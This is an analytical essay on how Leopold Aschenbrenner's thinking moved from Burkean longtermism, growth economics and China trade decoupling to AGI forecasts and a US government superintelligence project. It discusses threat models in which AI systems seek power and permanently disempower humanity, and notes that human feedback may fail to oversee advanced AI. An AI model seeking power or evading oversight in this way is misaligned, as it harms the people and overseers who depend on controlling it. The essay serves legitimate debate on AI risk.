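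His view of German politics has held up better. He complained that most Germans under about 30 had never witnessed a transfer of power. Angela Merkel's party lost the chancellorship a year later, but the far right also grew, as he had warned it might if the mainstream denied voters a real choice. The Alternative for Germany came second in the 2025 federal election with about a fifth of the vote. Immigration and the cost of living may explain its rise as well as the lack of choice does. He also took the case for dull politics seriously, acknowledging that West Germany's founders had made politics boring on purpose and that conformity might be "the price we pay for peace".

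### Tradition, growth and new dangers

Aschenbrenner's sixth proposition praises growth as a force that has done good over long periods. But Cato Unbound's *Economic Growth Isn't Just Ethical, It's Sublime* (2019), a contribution to the debate on Cowen's book, points out that people have lived with sustained growth for only about 250 years. Our species is a few hundred thousand years old, and Aschenbrenner wrote a few lines after the proposition that zero growth "has arguably been the historical norm". Anyone who judges institutions by their age therefore has far more reason to trust the village and the church than the growing economy.

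Burke offers an answer to this difficulty in a passage that Aschenbrenner copied into his appendix. Burke wrote that people should judge old establishments by their effects, and presume they are good if the people are "happy, united, wealthy, and powerful". Growth does well by that standard. Yet in Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation, the danger from growth rises for centuries before it falls, so people would have seen two and a half good centuries by now whether growth eventually makes them safe or destroys them.

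The past is also a poor guide to dangers that have never occurred. People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, even if it survived by great luck. Aschenbrenner had just read about such luck in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*. He reported in his reading notes that Soviet commanders in Cuba in 1962 had tactical nuclear weapons and permission to use them, and that Washington learned this only in 1992. The available history therefore understated the danger for thirty years.

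He can answer that nuclear war is still war and an engineered pandemic is still a plague, so history at least shows which kinds of danger to watch. This is reasonable, but we can learn little from past wars about whether humanity could survive one with thousands of nuclear warheads, and history is even less help with a danger unlike any before it.

Aschenbrenner called it the "irony of longtermism" that many people who care about the world billions of years from now end up "extremely focused on the short-term", for example by trying to make sure that AI goes well. He hoped Burkean longtermism would be more patient. But their short-term focus is consistent with caring about the far future. If a catastrophe could come within decades and would be permanent, preventing it is the main thing anyone can do for the far future. Whether they should be more patient depends on how near the danger is,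 which can't be determined from Burke or family memory. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and China, which he put on his own list, are also concerns for the next few decades.

Growth may also destroy the traditions that Aschenbrenner wanted to keep. He conceded much of this to Yeoh. He said that societies have become more secular as they have become richer, so someone who believes that religion is true should count this as a harm of growth. He also suggested that rich people may treat enjoying life without children as a kind of luxury good. Burke thought that commerce had grown up under the protection of religion and old manners, and he warned that trade and manufacture "may decay with their natural protecting principles". If growth wears those principles away, a Burkean has to ask whether it can last without them.

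The essay's general answer to charges of this kind is that conservation and correction are twin principles. Aschenbrenner quoted Burke's remark that a state with no way to change has no way to preserve itself. This answer works for institutional repairs that a country can try and then reverse, such as new voting rules, but less well for changes that nobody can undo, such as the loss of a religious culture or the invention of a new weapon. A fast-growing economy may also alter the conditions of a test of time before the result is known. Burke asked for "infinite caution" from anyone who would pull down an institution that had served people tolerably well for ages, but few people have developed new technology with such caution.

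Aschenbrenner's medieval example shows a further difficulty. Christianity was the inherited tradition of the Middle Ages, and its oldest institutions blessed holy war. A presumption in favour of tradition would have supported the crusader. Free debate and the willingness to doubt inherited beliefs could have stopped him. Slavery, too, lasted for thousands of years before people turned against it. Aschenbrenner's propositions include no rule for choosing between tradition and error correction when they conflict, and error correction was right in the cases that matter most to modern readers.

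### Replies and other conservative cases

The essay drew little published response. The one substantial discussion that is easy to find is *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*, a 2023 Vox article by the science writer Richard Fisher. Fisher liked Aschenbrenner's idea of civilization as an "intergenerational enterprise" but thought he had the relationship between longtermism and duty to posterity backwards. In Fisher's view, longtermism is a modern variant of that very old principle, which he also found in the Iroquois Confederacy and among the Meru of Kenya. A reader shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum and quoted the lines about Aschenbrenner as part of a favourite passage, but the post received no comments.

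In Cato Unbound's *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* (2019), the philosopher Agnes Callard observed that Cowen's advice mostly amounts to carrying on as before, with steady growth and the present institutions. The same complaint applies to Aschenbrenner, who granted that what he had outlined was in some ways "just … conservatism". His views on birth rates and parallel societies go further than that, but he gave the least evidence for them.

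Philosophers have built the conservative case more carefully. In *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, a 2015 lecture at the University of Oxford, Samuel Scheffler argued that our reasons to care about future people depend on our attachment to things we already value and want to last. This argument doesn't rely on having descendants, so it applies to people without children, and it explains why extinction would also be a loss to the living. Barrett and Schmidt start from longtermism and reach a view closer to Burke's. They argue that the standard case for longtermism is more robust when it guides the building and shaping of institutions than when it guides individual action.

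Burke's contract also includes the dead. In *Longtermism and its Limits* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Jordan Walters asks how a strict longtermist could justify the roughly $39 billion a year that the American funeral business takes in, when the money could go towards preventing extinction. He imagines a pill that would remove all grief and attachment to the past, leaving people free to care about the future, and expects that most would refuse it. *A Partnership for the Ages* (2022) defends Burke's idea on these lines, with a duty to leave the world a decent place and a separate duty to respect the legacy of the past. Aschenbrenner was grateful to his ancestors and wanted to learn from them, but he did not say what the living should give up for their sake.

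## From trade with China to AGI: what carried over and what changed

Aschenbrenner listed authoritarian China among his Burkean concerns in July 2021. Six months earlier, in *The Economics of Decoupling*, he had asked what would happen if a war cut America off from Chinese goods. He wrote that the United States had experienced this on a small scale during the pandemic, when it could not make enough N95 masks because most of the world's polypropylene came from China. He challenged economists' common argument that trade keeps the peace by pointing out that Japan depended on American supplies before the Second World War and went to war anyway. Losing a few percentage points of national income seemed minor to him compared with losing a world war, and he warned that people who cling too tightly to free trade would end up with "a liberalism unable to defend itself".

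### Tariffs and the five-dollar component

He defined the vulnerability of an import as the harm that would follow if it stopped arriving. That harm is large when people badly need the good and domestic firms can't easily make it. Economists can measure both conditions with elasticities, which give the percentage change in the quantity people buy or sell for each 1% change in price. If a country uses D units of a good, makes S of them and imports the remaining M, the elasticity of its demand for imports is

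ε_M = (D/M)·ε_D + (S/M)·ε_S,

where ε_D is the elasticity of total demand and ε_S that of domestic supply. Neither term can be negative, so import demand is inelastic only when buyers won't give the good up and home producers can't replace it. These are the goods that matter in a war.

A general tariff barely reduces imports of goods that are hard to replace, such as the magnets used in motors and missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that import demand has an elasticity of 4 for toys and 0.2 for these magnets, and that Chinese sellers keep their prices the same. A 25% tariff then cuts toy imports by about 59% and magnet imports by about 4%. The trade figures improve, but America depends on Chinese magnets almost as much as before. Aschenbrenner thought "Buy American" rules failed for the same reason. If the government requires 75% of a product's value to be American, manufacturers will make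 the easiest 75% in America and keep importing the rest.

He proposed a "stress test" of American supply chains, in which the government would cut imports of every good by the same percentage and auction licences for the rest. In the illustration, a 5% cut would make a licence worth about 1% of the toy's price and 29% of the magnet's. Licence prices would therefore show which goods are critical, including some "$5 microchip component" that nobody had thought about and that he doubted a government board could find. Officials could then tax those imports or subsidise domestic production.

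The idea is a clever answer to a real problem, but licence prices would be an imperfect guide. They would show what buyers will pay in peacetime to keep the last 5% of their supply, and firms might cover such a small cut from their stocks even if losing the whole supply would ruin them. A luxury with devoted customers could also look critical. And if the government published the prices, Beijing would learn which exports to withhold.

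China withheld some rare earths in April 2025, when it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for several of them and for the magnets made from them. Some carmakers soon had to pause production. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about tariffs, but it doesn't test the quotas he proposed, because he had already named rare earths as a well-known weakness.

### How AI became his main subject

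In June 2021 Aschenbrenner still suspected that AI might matter less than some people thought. He quantified his doubts that summer, when he reviewed a draft report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. Carlsmith had divided the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. Aschenbrenner (2021) accepted three of Carlsmith's estimates and lowered the others in *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

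| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 25% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% |
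| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 0.5% |

Aschenbrenner's main reason for optimism was error correction. He argued that society already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that they keep one another in check. His examples were Amazon and China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He thought a dangerous AI would likewise face rival AIs and the American military. Carlsmith replied that competition among the powerful does not necessarily protect the weak, since chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them even though humans constantly compete with one another.

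Aschenbrenner's views had changed considerably by 29 March 2023, when he posted *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He used "alignment" to mean getting AI systems to reliably do what their operators tell them. He recalled thinking that plenty of people were working on it, until he "got to see things more up close". He now estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning in general. He expected the usual training method, which relies on people to judge an AI's answers, to fail once the answers became too complicated for people to judge. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. This is ten times his 2021 figure, for a period less than half as long, although the two estimates cover somewhat different scenarios.

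Even then he expected AI to automate about 90% of work rather than all of it, and he thought only full automation, for example of all scientific research, would have unparalleled consequences. Fifteen months later, in *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He had reversed his position on the importance of AI and taken up the short-term concern with it that he had called the "irony of longtermism".

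In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner explains the change by saying that he had taken these ideas seriously for years but kept them "quarantined in models and probability estimates". He writes that he could now see which computers, algorithms and people would produce AGI, and that the prospect felt "extremely visceral". In 2021 he had also used the word "visceral" for the sense of time that his great-grandmother's stories gave him.

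Aschenbrenner's growth economics may explain more of the change than he said. In Chad Jones's theory, growth depends on how many people look for ideas. AI that replaces researchers would remove that limit, but AI that only helps them would not. So he could keep the theory and change only his estimate of what AI would be able to do. This would also explain why falling birth rates, a major worry of his in 2021, are absent from the three tenets of "AGI realism" he set out in 2024. If machines can do the research, growth no longer needs a growing population. He did not draw this connection in those passages.

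### China and the use of history

Of his early beliefs, his fear of authoritarian China changed least. In 2021 he wrote that "the shadow of totalitarianism" had twice come close to covering the world, and in the 2024 chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that "Twice in the 20th century tyranny threatened the globe". The chapter also repeats, almost word for word, a passage from the Burkean essay in which he quotes Holmes on "fighting faiths" and puts his trust in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition" and adaptation.

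In 2021, Aschenbrenner used the passage to argue for patience, religious liberty and distrust of grand plans. In 2024, he used it to argue that democracies must reach superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, before China does. He reasoned that past dictatorships eventually fell, but a ruler with obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detection might never lose power, leaving the society unable to correct its mistakes. He also wrote that it would be hard for "anyone" to resist using such power to impose a plan on humanity, so the danger he described is not limited to China's government.

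Aschenbrenner also continued to argue from history. The Burkean advice had been to guard against "wars and plagues and tyranny". *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, from April 2023, answered a post in which Cowen had asked people worried about AI for historical reasoning instead of "nine-part arguments". Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever built. He drew two lessons from history about such weapons, that the free world must have them first and that it must be able to control them. He recalled how close Cold War accidents had come to starting a nuclear war.

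In *Situational Awareness* he relied more heavily on single cases. He used the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000, to argue that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is decisive. He argued that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into ten years, a lead of two or three years would be just as decisive. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumed tenfold speed-up, and the Gulf War provides no evidence for that assumption.

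His attitude to forecasting changed more than his interest in history did. He told Cowen that he "wouldn't put much weight on any specific scenario". Fourteen months later he published the scenario he considered the single most likely course of the decade, with dates for nearly every stage, though he warned that he had almost certainly got important parts wrong.

### Speed and safety

Aschenbrenner consistently opposed stopping technological progress, but his reasons changed several times. In the 2021 review he called society "wayyy too risk-averse", pointing to regulators who had paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects. He found this caution reassuring about AI, because such a society would shut down a system that misbehaved.

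By 2023 Aschenbrenner was using the same caution as a reason to spend more on safety. He argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that nobody would let a company release an AI widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so a company that wanted to beat China had to solve alignment first. In his reply to Cowen, he rejected both halting AI and charging ahead, and called for a research effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. This is close to the growth paper, in which a society becomes safe by moving more of its scientists into safety work.

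In 2024 he had less confidence in society's caution. He feared that competition would push AI companies to "simply race through the intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. He wanted America to move quickly so that it could slow down later. With a two-year lead over China, it could spend six months checking that its systems were safe, but a two-month lead would leave no time for that.

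The 2024 argument for speed differs from the one in his growth paper, where faster progress for everyone can shorten the time people spend living with dangerous technologies. The 2024 argument relies on a lead over China, which provides time for safety work. If China is a year behind and both countries double their pace, China will reach America's present level in six months, which halves that time. The argument therefore supports going faster than China or slowing China down, but not faster progress in general. It does address a weakness of the early model, which assumed a single planner for the whole world. A coalition far enough ahead could make some of the choices the planner makes in the model.

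### From markets to a government project

His view of government changed sharply. In the trade essay, he wanted officials to set the aim and use prices to identify the critical goods. In April 2023 he still wrote that "we don't have to rely on dysfunctional government here". He preferred private funding for alignment research and voluntary, independent audits of AI companies.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *IV. The Project*, to predicting that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He acknowledged that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in an industry, and that he had applied the same rule to AGI until he joined an AI lab.

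He gave several reasons for the exception. Private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. Superintelligence might give a chief executive enough power to overthrow the government. Competing companies would cut corners on safety, and ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation changed every week. Only a state could bargain with other countries over who may build such systems and offer to share the peaceful benefits with those that agreed not to.

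He expected the project to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than outright nationalisation. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would supply trillions of dollars, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Private firms would develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

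Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project would happen whether or not anyone liked it. A writer who distrusts grand schemes can predict one without contradicting himself, but Aschenbrenner also defended the project as the only sane option. He told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about whether it would be good.

### Would Burke have approved?

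Aschenbrenner defended the project as "simply a Burkean argument". In 2021 he had written that the core of Burke's conservatism is "time as test". He now argued that American courts, elections, laws and military norms had passed that test by restraining a government with enormous destructive power, while the special arrangements meant to restrain AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days after about 700 employees threatened to leave.

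Patel thought the same principle supported the opposite conclusion. The division of power between government and private business has also lasted for hundreds of years, he said, and the state would upset it by taking over the most important technology. Aschenbrenner answered that the division had lasted because the government always had the biggest guns. Patel also asked why America should try to beat an authoritarian system by putting superintelligence under top-down control, and why it should rush into a change that would be hard to undo. Aschenbrenner replied that the government would probably act too late, as it had with Covid, and would not take over before the danger was plain.

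*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a critical essay on his forecasts, argues that a follower of Burke would prefer slower state involvement, better governance inside the companies and several firms working in parallel, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to save old institutions by radical means. The essay also grants that his case is conditional on AGI arriving within about a decade and deciding national security. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) challenges the first condition, arguing that the forecast of imminent AGI relies on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* challenges the second, arguing that treating AI chiefly as a matter of national security is itself dangerous, and that Aschenbrenner gave too little thought to a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

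Aschenbrenner has a fair answer to the charge of radicalism. If superintelligence is coming soon, somebody will control it, and leaving it to a few executives would be at least as great a break with the past. "The radical proposal is not The Project," he wrote. This is a good Burkean argument about who should hold a powerful weapon, but a weaker one for building that weapon as fast as possible, which is the kind of ambitious plan he had told longtermists to distrust.

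The old checks may also stop working under the conditions he predicted. He relied partly on generals refusing illegal orders, but he also expected robots, which could be perfectly obedient, to replace soldiers and police. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". Aschenbrenner told Patel that AIs could be trained to follow the constitution. That safeguard depends on solving alignment, which by his own account nobody had yet done.

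So far, the government has not behaved as he expected. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the leading AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing some sales of advanced chips to China. His deadline had not yet passed, but the record gives little support to his assumption that officials would put security ahead of commerce once AI became powerful.

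### What he has said about the connection

Aschenbrenner has written little about how his early and later ideas fit together. Besides the appeal to Burke, his most direct remark is a footnote in *The Project* addressed to his "Progress Studies brethren", the circle around Cowen and others who study what makes societies advance. He wrote that they had spent years asking why American research institutions declined and how to revive them, and that making the project work would be "the culmination of your intellectual project". He presented the project as a continuation of their interest in progress, though it required far more government than he had previously wanted.

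The wording of his two manifestos suggests another continuity, which he has not pointed out. In 2021 he wrote that many smart people had converged on a view "I will dub Burkean longtermism", and in 2024 that the smartest people in AI had converged on one "I will dub AGI Realism". Both times he set out his position in a short list of principles.

The December 2025 revision of the growth paper is the clearest later return to Aschenbrenner's early themes, and it is more cautious about speed than his 2020 magazine article. In July 2026, the front page of his blog listed no essay newer than *Situational Awareness*. On that page he described his economic research as something he did "in a past life", but he still featured *Burkean Longtermism* among his selected posts.
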